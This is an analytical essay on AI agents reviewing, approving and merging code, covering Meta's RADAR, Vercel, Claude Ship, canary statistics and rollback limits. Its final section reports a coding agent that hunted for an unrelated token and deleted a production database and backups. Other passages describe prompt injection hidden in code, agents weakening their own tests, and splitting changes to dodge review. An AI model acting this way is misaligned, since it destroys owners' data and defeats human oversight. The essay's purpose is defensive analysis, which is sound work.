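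Trellis (2026) reports a better result after its developers adopted coding agents. Output grew by 55% but review comments grew by only 19%, or about 23% fewer comments per unit of output. Trellis interprets this as a lighter burden for reviewers. There may have been fewer problems to comment on, or reviewers may have been reading less carefully, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

People can find problems in agents' code when they take the time to look. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. Human review also seems more likely to gain independence than lose it when an agent writes the code, since a person doesn't share the model's training, though Monperrus argues the opposite. The practical problem is that people have too little time to review the code.

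Finally, he claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their hours on it, and he calls agents' reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Agents' reviews are easier to record, but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes, and models don't always give the same answer twice. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested four Claude models on security prompts and found that, on average, only about 81% of repeated verdicts matched the most common one.

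Wang's article offers some evidence of a benefit. Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share it later had to revert fell by over 40%, while machines did most of the reviewing. But the team still requires a person to approve riskier changes, so its experience provides little evidence about removing people altogether.

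Monperrus also answers several objections. To reduce missed defects and shared blind spots, he suggests requiring agreement from several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and using specialised models for security. He admits that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, which could reach the reviewing agents through the code under review. He would handle architecture and ethics mainly outside pull-request review, in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release.

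He keeps human approval for architectural decisions with long-term consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He also keeps it for changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has been given.

The shop's library update belongs in that last group, because the accounts department's rounding rule wasn't written anywhere the reviewer could see. But Monperrus also lists dependency updates among the routine changes for which an agent's approval is enough. The update fits both groups, and nobody could have known which one mattered without reading the release notes and asking the accounts department. His exception is sensible, but a pipeline can't use the type of change to determine when it applies.

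### Reviewers and fixers that don't stop

In a headless pipeline, the reviewer's comments often go straight to another agent, which changes the code and requests a new review. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines a loop as an agent acting, testing its results and adjusting until it meets a goal. Osmani is happy to delegate a task fully only when he has a very clear idea of its stopping conditions. "No more findings" is a poor stopping condition, since a reviewer can nearly always find something else.

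In Wang's article of 15 October 2026, Anthropic reported that a pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixing in one night. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes the reviewer as spending most of its effort on pre-existing code, which could be read as code older than the pull request. According to @IT's more specific summary, the team checked when each repeatedly flagged line had last changed and found that about 59% of that code was already there at the first review, so the reviewer had been reporting old bugs a few at a time.

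The other 41% was presumably written during the loop, so some of the later findings may have concerned the fixes themselves. *Securing AI-Generated Code* found that 15% to 22% of the models' repairs added a new vulnerability. That rate alone wouldn't keep a loop going, because each fix would have to create at least one new finding on average. If one fix in five creates a new fault, ten findings lead to two more, and those two to fewer than one. For a loop to last 50 rounds, the reviewer probably has to keep missing problems it could have reported at the start, or keep raising points too small to matter.

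Small points cost more when an agent is the author. A person can ignore a suggestion about a variable name, but agents tend to act on every comment, and each change leads to another review. Anthropic's team changed its rules for repeat reviews and began tracking the number of rounds alongside recall. @IT reports the effect on internal pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed within one round of review and fixing | 65% | 78% |
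| Needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

A reviewer that missed more bugs would produce the same improvement, so these figures should be reported with a measurement of recall. Anthropic runs its reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and prioritizes catching bugs over reducing the number of review rounds.

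According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. For a headless run, the cap on rounds should be in the script that starts the agents, and reaching it shouldn't count as a pass. The shop's script could leave the pull request open until morning with the remaining findings listed. A cap also limits an agent's chances of a lucky approval, because if verdicts on the same code vary, repeated reviews may produce a clean one even when nothing has improved.

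Two other rules would shorten most loops. Under the first, the reviewer reports everything it finds in the first round, and later rounds cover only the fixes, the code they affect, and any newly discovered serious faults. Under the second, the pipeline requires fixes only for serious findings. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a machine-readable count of findings by severity, which would make the second rule possible.

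The fixing agent should also be allowed to decline to fix a problem. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), Imbue, a company that builds tools for coding agents, advises giving the fixer softer instructions so that it can leave hard problems for a person. The paper describes experiments with separate agents on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Some started from solutions that already passed every test, so that any damage from the review and repair would be easy to see.

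## Rules that let low-risk changes merge without a person

After a model reviews a change and finds no problems, something still has to merge it. If branch protection requires an approval, a rule has to determine when software may give it. Under such a rule at the shop, the library update counted as low-risk and merged before anyone had read it.

The rule can be very simple. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a bot that approves a pull request only if every change in it is of a type listed as harmless. One type is a whitespace change in PHP code, which doesn't affect what the program does. A rule like this should make few mistakes, but it can't approve much. Newer rules use models to approve changes that do affect how a program works.

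### The stages of Meta's RADAR

In one year, the amount of code per change at Meta roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of coding agents. Reviewers couldn't keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system the company built in response. RADAR puts each change through a series of checks and sends any change that fails one to a human reviewer.

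The first check is where the change came from, because the source determines which later checks apply.

| Source of the change | What the source must have | Checks on each change |
|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed edit in many places | Prior approval of the program | Fixed rules only |
| A similar program that uses a language model | Prior approval of its set-up | Fixed rules, risk score, model review |
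| RACER, Meta's agent for routine code maintenance | A good record for that type of task | The same, plus a daily limit |
| A person | An eligible role and a place on an on-call rota | The same, with a stricter risk threshold by default |

RACER follows written instructions called runbooks, such as one for removing unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and has enough merged changes to judge it by. People must also have rejected or reverted few of its changes. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, only the other can skip review. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.

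RADAR then applies fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the American law on companies' financial reporting), and code that already requires additional reviews from automatic approval. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight. For changes written by people, it rejects unfinished work, anything a reviewer has already turned down, and changes that contain certain phrases or file types.

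The next stage removes changes with too high a Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. A language model then sorts each part of a remaining change into categories such as formatting, added logging or removal of unused code, and looks for bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes. It can approve a change only if it places every part in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

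RACER and RADAR use test results at different points. RACER runs its checks before it submits a change, and retries if the build or tests fail. For a change written by a person, RADAR checks the CI results near the start.

Approved changes from bots merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. People can merge their own approved changes immediately, and a colleague reviews the code afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria skip that later review. Meta can pause a source of changes after a safety incident.

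Adams and colleagues don't report how many changes each stage removes, so a company copying RADAR can't tell which stages it could leave out. At least one organisation within Meta has set the risk threshold for bots so loosely that it effectively relies on the language model instead.

### Raising the risk threshold

Meta built the Diff Risk Score by further training its Llama language model to rate the risk of code changes. Teams originally used the score to decide which changes could go ahead during a code freeze, a period such as the holiday shopping season when releases normally stop. During one major event in 2024, they used it to let through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back.

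RADAR ranks changes by score and sets the threshold as a percentile, so P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes. The default is P5 for changes written by people and P20 for those from most AI sources. Runbooks with a strong record get P50.

During the rollout, Meta raised the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but they don't give the rate before. They also report reverts and incidents only for the rollout as a whole, so their claim that safety remained stable is hard to check. The incident rate among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be the most useful figure, because the new threshold added those changes, and combining them with the safer quarter could hide an increase in incidents.

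### A fiftyfold gap from sorting alone

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

RADAR is designed to select the safer changes, so the two groups differed from the start, which makes these ratios less impressive. Suppose people review 100,000 changes in the ordinary way, and half of them are low-risk.

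| | Changes | Incident rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes | 50,000 | 0.02% | 10 |
| Other changes | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |

Even before any automation, the low-risk changes have one fiftieth of the incident rate of the other changes. Without review, the number of incidents would stay at 10 if reviewers had been catching nothing in that group. If they had been stopping half of the incidents, the number would double to 20, and the low-risk changes would still look 25 times as safe as the others.

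The risk score can produce a large gap in incident rates by itself. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, 6 of them are among the 100 flagged changes and 4 are among the other 900, so the flagged group's incident rate is 13.5 times that of the rest. RADAR's other filters should widen the gap further. Sorting changes by risk would also explain why the gap for reverts is so much smaller, since the score mainly predicts incidents.

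The published rates are per change reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62% of those. If the rest never reached production, the incident rate per change RADAR merged would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, rather than 1/50.

Adams and colleagues treat their results as observational, acknowledging that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the changes RADAR reviews are "qualitatively different" from those people usually review. They also had experts examine the incidents, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. The experts' judgment is the paper's only direct evidence about what human review would have added, and the footnote doesn't explain how they reached it.

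The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. The median time spent in review was 35% shorter. These figures come from comparing trends between groups of changes over time, but the paper doesn't fully describe the model it used.

A randomised trial would settle the safety question. Meta could take changes that had passed every stage, send a random half to human reviewers before merging, and merge the rest without review. In the invented example, if reviewers stop half of the incidents, merging without review would raise the incident rate from 0.02% to 0.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, Meta would need about 118,000 changes in each group. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day, with 60% approved, that would take just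 over two weeks. But people would have to review half of the changes, which is work RADAR was meant to save them.

An easier option is to compare changes just on either side of the threshold. A change at the 49th percentile is about as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can skip human review. The result would apply only to changes near the threshold, but that is where Meta most needs to know whether the rule is too loose.

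### Vercel compares low-risk changes with each other

Vercel, a web hosting company, made a fairer comparison with far fewer changes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the repository for Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. It gets over 400 pull requests a week. Each used to need a person's approval and took 29 hours on average to merge. More than half of the approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of the pull requests in under five minutes.

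The company used Google's Gemini model to label each pull request HIGH or LOW risk from its title, description and changed lines. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure were HIGH. Styling, documentation, tests, restructured code and features still switched off were LOW. The model had to quote lines from the change before giving a label, so that it didn't rely on the title alone.

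Vercel introduced the system in three phases. First, the model labelled pull requests without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. Then the model posted its labels and reasons as comments, and engineers could click "Incorrect?" to dispute them. Finally, a LOW label counted as an approval.

Vercel's team decided in advance to stop if engineers turned against the system, or if reverts or rollbacks rose to three times their usual rate. For reverts, that meant going from 1.7% to 5.1% of pull requests. This limit was loose, because only about 0.2% of low-risk pull requests led to reverts, and even a tenfold increase in that figure would have left the rate for the whole repository below 3%. The team's separate limit of 1% for pull requests that skipped review was more useful.

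| Low-risk pull requests | Number | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without review | 671 | 0 |
| Reviewed anyway | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. The reviewed and unreviewed changes all had a LOW label, so this comparison avoids most of the selection effect present in Meta's. Some selection effect remains, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were less sure about.

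There were also only two reverts. If review had no effect, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, so it may be higher than the rate for reviewed ones.

Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. One rollback followed an incident caused by a redirect change that the model had labelled HIGH and a person had approved.

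The best evidence for Vercel's approach may come from the riskier changes. Large high-risk pull requests waited 9 hours for a first review, down from 24.7, and each reviewer had about 5 pull requests a week, down from 13. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. But the share of high-risk changes approved very quickly barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, so the extra time didn't make every reviewer more careful.

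### Approval as a product feature

Meta and Vercel built their own systems. By the end of 2026, other companies could get something similar by changing a setting.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that each Copilot review would include an opinion on whether the pull request was ready to approve. By default this opinion doesn't count towards merging, but an administrator can allow Copilot to supply one of the approvals a repository requires. If someone pushes new commits afterwards, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval, as it does a human reviewer's under the same rule.

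Administrators can limit Copilot to certain file paths. That works well for a documentation folder, but a path is a poor guide to how risky a particular edit is. The shop's file of library versions might get a harmless security update one night and the new rounding rule the next.

If a team's only protection is "one approval required", turning on Copilot approvals may also remove the need for human approval without the team intending it. Anthropic warns its customers that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards such a requirement, and advises them to require a review from the code's designated owners.

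Anthropic introduced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. It combines the company's existing reviewer with two agents, Claude Approvals and PR Steward. PR Steward fixes failed checks and responds to comments. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) says that teams write their approval policy in plain language in a repository file. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes, reserve others for people, and take the reviewer's findings into account.

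With GitHub's auto-merge on and a suitable policy, a change can merge "without a person touching it", according to Claude Ship's documentation, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that a policy can also require human approval but let the change's author provide it. A developer who starts an agent could then be the only person to approve its work.

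Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, where Claude reports what it would have approved but approves nothing. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Anthropic's own Claude Code team keeps people involved in most kinds of product change. @IT summarises its rules:

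| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that are behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second model can call for a human review even when the risk level doesn't require one, and changes to some files always need human review. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

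A shift toward easier changes could also explain why this team's share of reverted pull requests fell by over 40% while its merges more than doubled. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in June and reverts 20. In September it merges 1,000 similar changes and again reverts 20, but it also merges 1,000 easy ones and reverts 2. Its revert rate has fallen from 2% to 1.1%, a drop of 45%, although its review process hasn't improved. Anthropic could rule out this explanation by publishing the revert rate for each risk level.

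### Who controls each rule

| | Who may use it | Excluded files | What forces a human review | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Approved programs and runbooks, eligible Meta employees | Open-source code, financial reporting code, blocklisted files | Failing any stage | Each organisation within Meta, for its own thresholds |
| Vercel's system | Trusted contributors to the repository | Files with designated owners | A HIGH label, 100 or more changed files, or an invalid answer from the model | The team that runs it; engineers can dispute labels |
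| Copilot approvals | Paying Copilot users whose administrators allow it | Any path an administrator leaves out | No approval from Copilot | Administrators of the enterprise, organisation or repository |
| Claude Ship | Team and Enterprise customers on GitHub, with some exceptions for data protection settings | Whatever the policy names | Whatever the policy names | Anyone who can get an edit to the policy file merged; administrators can switch approvals off |

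Claude Ship uses the policy file on the repository's default branch, so a pull request that loosens the policy shouldn't benefit from its own edit, but later ones will once it merges. Claude could approve that edit as routine if the existing policy treats the file as ordinary text. CodeAnt, which sells a competing tool, never automatically approves a pull request that changes its policy file. Claude Ship customers can get similar protection by giving the file a human owner and requiring that owner's approval.

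Companies also differ on which changes they consider safe. Vercel puts tests in the low-risk group, and cubic, another seller of automatic approvals, suggests test-only changes and small configuration edits as candidates. Meta excludes some test-related runbooks from RADAR and reports that configuration changes are among the main causes of its incidents. Meta's caution about tests seems right when agents also write the product code, since they could weaken the tests meant to check their work.

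### Changes in the wrong category

A rule can fail by classifying a risky change as low-risk. Vercel's model labels 7% of data integrity changes and 8% of security changes LOW. Some of these may be harmless, and others are in files whose owners must approve them anyway. The model labels only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH, so it rarely makes the opposite mistake.

Vercel says it prefers unnecessary reviews to missed risks, but its model defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. That default would probably let the shop's library update through, because the evidence of risk is in the release notes. A fixed rule would catch the update if it required a person to review every update to libraries involved in pricing, and if someone knew which libraries those were.

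An attacker can also cause a mislabelling by hiding instructions for the model in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and gives the model no tools. It argues that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved, but an attacker would aim to get a high-risk change labelled LOW. The limit on changed files and the list of protected files would still apply, since neither depends on the model.

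### Large changes in small pieces

Most of these rules apply to one pull request at a time, so an author can avoid human review by splitting a large change into smaller pull requests. Vercel sends any pull request with 100 or more changed files to a person, and CodeAnt won't approve one with more than 300. Ten pull requests with 90 files each could change 900 files without reaching either limit.

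Splitting work into small changes is normally good practice, because reviewers understand them better. But if an agent is told to keep pull requests small, or if its small ones merge quickly while its large ones wait, it may produce a series of changes that nobody has considered as a whole, even without trying to evade anything.

An agent could use three pull requests to replace the shop's discount calculation. The first adds a new calculation that nothing uses yet. The second connects it to the checkout behind a switch that is off. Both could count as low-risk under Vercel's rules and those of the Claude Code team. The third turns the switch on by changing one word in a settings file, which changes every customer's total.

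The simplest defence is to require a person to approve turning on a switch that affects customers, and to show that person all the earlier changes behind it. A team can also add up what one agent or task has changed over a week and apply the size limit to the total. RADAR's daily limits restrict how many changes a runbook can merge, but they don't account for the combined effect of those changes.

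### Random audits

Reverts and "Incorrect?" clicks reveal only the mistakes that someone noticed. To estimate how many went unnoticed, a team can have people review a random sample of the changes that merged automatically. Vercel's engineers voluntarily reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, but those reviews can't replace a random sample because the engineers chose which changes to review.

Suppose the shop grows, and its agents propose 10,000 changes a year. The rule approves 6,000 and sends 4,000 to people, who find that 680 really needed human judgment. The shop also audits 300 of the approved changes and finds 6 that should have gone to a person. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 120 among all 6,000. The rule's false-negative rate is then

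120 ÷ (120 + 680) = 15%

With only 6 cases, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the 2% figure is about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the false-negative rate could be between about 7% and 28%. But the shop now knows that the rule misses more than a few changes, which it couldn't have learned from a year without reverts.

Even if an audit of n changes finds no mistakes, the true mistake rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or 1% for 300 changes. To show that fewer than 0.02% of changes cause incidents, a team would need to audit 15,000 changes without finding one that did. Audits are therefore better for finding misclassified changes than for measuring the rate of rare incidents.

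The auditors can also miss misclassified changes. If they recognise only 60% of them, the 2% they find corresponds to a true rate of about 3.3%. A team can measure how many they miss by planting a few known faults among the changes they audit. It should also mix in changes that went through ordinary human review and hide which is which, because an auditor who knows that a change has already passed every check may read it less carefully.

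RADAR already has most of what it would need to review a random sample of changes. When a person's change passes the first set of criteria, a colleague reviews it after it merges, but changes that meet the stricter criteria can skip that review. Meta could still review a random 1% of those changes after they merge, without delaying any of them. At the shop, an auditor would still have to open the library's release notes to notice the new rounding rule.

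## Staged release, monitoring and automatic rollback

An audit finds a bad merge days or weeks later. A team can catch some bad merges sooner by watching what happens as the new version reaches its first users. The shop sent its library update to 1% of shoppers, saw no rise in errors, and had released it to everyone by four in the morning.

### What can still stop merged code

| Check | How it works | What triggers it | Result |
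|---|---|---|---|
| Tests between merge and release | Automated jobs test a snapshot of the main branch | A failing test | Users stay on the old version |
| Feature flag | A setting turns one feature on or off without a new release | Errors or complaints linked to that feature | A person or program turns the feature off |
| Canary release | A small share of requests goes to the new version | More errors or slower responses than on the old version | The share stops growing or drops to zero |
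| Automatic rollback | A program watches measurements after the release | A measurement crosses a set limit | The previous version returns |

A canary release compares the new version with the old one over the same period because error rates can change for reasons unrelated to the release. If an online shop's card-payment provider has problems for an hour, both versions fail more often, but the difference between them stays about the same. With a fixed error-rate limit, those failures could trigger a rollback even though the release didn't cause them.

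In Anthropic's deployment lesson, a status tool waits until five minutes after the release, then reports the server error rate at each endpoint, an address that handles one kind of request. The agent's prompt tells it to roll back if any endpoint is above 1%, so a language model decides whether to call the rollback tool. It will probably decide correctly, but an ordinary program would compare the two numbers the same way every time. Anthropic does not rely on the model to raise alarms for its own systems. *Claude on call* describes alerting there as deterministic, with Claude posting its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

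### Thirty thousand merges a day

Anthropic now does much of its testing after changes are merged but before they are released. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The average time between merges therefore fell from about 35 seconds to about 2.9 seconds.

@IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* ("Within a Year, Other Companies Too Will Say Git Has Reached Its Limit") reports that thousands of changes merge in parallel at Anthropic, and that a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work there. Even if each change held the lock for only three seconds, the queue would grow all day.

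Testing changes in batches doesn't keep the queue from backing up either. Suppose a test run takes ten minutes, 208 more changes arrive in that time, and 1% of changes fail. The chance that a batch of 208 contains no failure is 0.99²⁰⁸, or about 12%. The other 88% of batches would need to be split and retested while later batches wait.

Anthropic therefore focuses on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts. The company also replaced Git, the standard program for storing code history, with its own system, Scion. Seven people built Scion and several related tools in five months.

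With a merge queue, a merged change has been approved and has passed its tests together with everything ahead of it. Without the queue, the approval covers only the proposed lines and their purpose. The team finds out later whether those lines work with the hundreds of others merged in the same few minutes, and by then Claude may have rewritten some of the approved lines to resolve a conflict. GitHub's rule for cancelling outdated approvals doesn't apply to repairs made after the merge. A team working without a queue should treat each repair as a new change with its own approval, and record exactly which snapshot it tested and released.

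The approval may also cover less. Anthropic's engineers still review every change to Scion, but Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the company as saying that they "now examine the intent of the change" instead of reading every line. If that practice spread to the rest of the company's code, many lines would reach pre-release testing without close examination by anything except a model.

Late testing also makes faults harder to trace. At Anthropic's September rate, 1,250 changes are merged in an hour. If a snapshot fails because of one of them, a program can find it by binary search in about 11 test runs. Meanwhile, any agent that starts work from the broken main branch copies the fault.

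Few companies have to accept these drawbacks yet. When Shopify, which makes software for online shops, was merging about 400 commits a day, it described a merge queue that tested changes before merging them. Base Power, an energy company with about 200 pull requests a week, did the opposite of Anthropic. Companies usually run long tests after a merge or overnight, but Base Power's *Merge, Don't Queue* explains that it made changes pass them before merging because nobody could review that many pull requests thoroughly.

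Anthropic expects other companies to run into the same scaling problems it has within 6 to 12 months. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) also reports pressure on merge queues, though GitLab is building a product to relieve it. GitLab's customers pushed code 50% more often over the past year, a much smaller increase than Anthropic's twelvefold rise in four months.

### How many requests it takes to notice a fault

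Suppose a new version has a fault that makes 1 request in 1,000 fail, at random. The chance that a request succeeds is 1 − p, where p is 0.001. The chance that n requests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 3,000 requests, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Requests to the new version | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
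| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If the shop gets 20,000 requests an hour at night, a 1% canary gets 200. At most 400 requests would have gone to the canary in the two hours before everyone had the new version, so the chance of it hitting this fault at least once was at most one in three. The odds are worse if the fault isn't random. A bug that affects only customers who pay by invoice may never come up at three in the morning.

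Even when the fault does appear, one failure isn't a reason to roll back, because running systems always produce some errors, such as those from dropped connections or badly formed requests. Suppose 2 requests in 1,000 fail on the old version. A sound new version would then produce about 6 errors in 3,000 requests, and a rule that rolled back at the first error would reject 99.8% of sound releases.

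The fault raises the expected number of errors from 6 to 9. But a sound version will sometimes produce 9 by chance, so the limit has to be higher than 9. The limit in the table is set so that about 4% of sound releases trigger a rollback.

| Requests to the new version | Errors expected without the fault | Errors expected with it | Roll back at | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
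| 3,000 | 6 | 9 | 11 errors | 29% |
| 30,000 | 60 | 90 | 74 errors | 96% |

So 3,000 requests are enough for the fault to show up, but it takes about ten times as many to tell it apart from ordinary errors. The shop's canary would need more than six days to receive that many at its night-time rate.

Sending 10% of requests to the new version would cut this to 15 hours, but the fault would still affect about as many customers before the alarm. The comparison needs about 30,000 requests either way, and the fault would make about 30 of them fail. A small canary is more useful against severe faults. If one request in five fails, the shop can expect about 10 failures among the first 50 requests, where it would normally see none, and it can roll back within 15 minutes.

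Anthropic's 1% limit would not reliably catch the 1-in-1,000 fault, because the total error rate would rise only to 0.3%. On a quiet endpoint that handles 20 requests in the five minutes, a single ordinary error is a 5% error rate, so the agent would roll back a sound release. Monitoring more measurements also increases false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, 56% of sound releases would trigger at least one false alarm.

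kevincox.ca's *Submitting Changes* (2022) notes that comparing versions statistically would take a lot of configuration, as well as a deployment tool that can split a batch of changes. The batches become a problem at high volume. If a company with 1,250 merges an hour released once an hour, a rollback for one bad change would also remove the other 1,249, including any urgent repairs. Feature flags let it turn off the faulty feature and keep the rest, provided the author put the change behind a flag.

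### Predicting which releases need more caution

During a live football match, a fault can spoil the broadcast before monitoring has collected enough errors to act on. Amazon's Prime Video therefore freezes all releases around big events, although only about 5% of its production changes lead to a reported incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify the risky changes so that the others could go ahead.

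The researchers used the reports that Prime Video's engineers must write after incidents to identify 149 commits that had caused one. They added 2,831 commits that hadn't, which kept the natural ratio of 1 to 19. Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured features of each change, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, and other programs counted breaches of coding style. A separate statistical model, trained on past examples, then estimated each change's risk from 28 such features.

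The best-balanced version had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. Applied to all 2,980 commits, this works out roughly as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused an incident | 117 | 32 | 149 |
| Didn't | 9 | 2,822 | 2,831 |
| Total | 126 | 2,854 | 2,980 |

A freeze based on the model would hold back about 4% of changes instead of all of them. The cleared changes would still include about 32 that caused incidents, or 1.1%, so they would need a canary release as well.

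Asking a language model directly for the verdict worked far worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, had nearly the same recall, but its precision was 15.7%, so it would have flagged about 740 changes to catch 116 of the risky ones. Newer models may do better, and training on code changes helps. In Meta's earlier work on easing code freezes, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a model trained on past changes outperformed a model more than twice its size.

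The number of changed lines and files was a weak predictor. A model that used only these counts did much worse than one that used only the structure of the code, and removing the counts from the full model did not make it perform worse. This counts against rules that send a change to a person mainly because it is large.

Prime Video hadn't yet tried the model on live releases. Kurup and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. They didn't split the data by date, so the training data could include changes made after the ones in the test set, which wouldn't be available in real use. On a public dataset from Apache projects, the model's precision fell to 68.9%, though its recall rose to 87.5%.

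They also intended the flag as a request for human review. A headless pipeline has no reviewer at night, but it could hold the flagged change until morning or give it a longer canary release than unflagged changes.

### Harm that outlasts the rollback

In *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports that it had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024 and 53 in the second quarter of 2026. Incidents rose to 2.9 times their earlier level while pull requests rose to about 2.5 times theirs, so each change was about as likely as before to cause an incident, or slightly more likely.

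Honeycomb now aims to make each failure easy to contain. It hasn't had an agent delete a database or a release corrupt customers' data, and it credits this to feature flags, scheduled releases and tight limits on what each program can access. But people had also reviewed every change, so its record doesn't show how well those controls would work alone.

A rollback contains a failure only if the old version puts things right, and often it doesn't.

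| What happened | After a rollback | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code went live | The old code runs again | Usually nothing more |
| A program deleted or overwrote data | The data is still missing | A backup, and a way to recover what changed since |
| A password or key leaked | Whoever copied it can still use it | A new key, and a check on how anyone used the old one |
| Customers got messages or charges | They still have them | Corrections and refunds |
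| The database's structure changed | The old code may no longer work with it | A structure that both versions can use |

Rolling back a program does not necessarily roll back its database. Suppose a new version of the shop's program renames the database column `price` to `net_price`. If the shop then rolls back the program, the old version queries `price`, which no longer exists, and fails on every page. It is safer to add `net_price` alongside `price`, keep both up to date through several releases, and remove `price` once no version the shop might return to uses it.

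Even for the library update, a rollback is incomplete, because it restores the old rounding rule for new orders but doesn't recover the missing cents on orders that customers have already paid for.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. He writes that the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database and all its volume-level backups with one call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

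TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* adds to Crane's account that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent looked for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's view that the surrounding systems mattered more than the model's decision. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the token's permissions extended across environments.

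Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, five days after the post, that Crane and Railway both said PocketOS had its data back. Railway's statement supports the central claim that there was data to restore. The agent's reasons, its search for a token and the nine seconds come from the account of Crane, a customer with a grievance against two suppliers, and the press repeated it. When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, but it wrote this explanation afterwards, so the list is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

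No canary release or error-rate alarm could have helped here, because the agent never released a new version and nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in, even someone watching the screen.

### Safeguards that must exist beforehand

If Crane's account is right, several ordinary arrangements had to fail together, and changing any of them would have limited the damage.

The agent could use a production token while working on something else, which separate credentials would have prevented. In Anthropic's lesson, the staging job holds only a staging token, so the production server rejects its requests. Each environment also has its own server, because a permission rule can name a tool but not the values the agent passes to it. With one shared server, permission to release to staging would also allow releases to production. The separation fails if someone leaves a production token in a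 file the agent can read, so tokens should also expire quickly.

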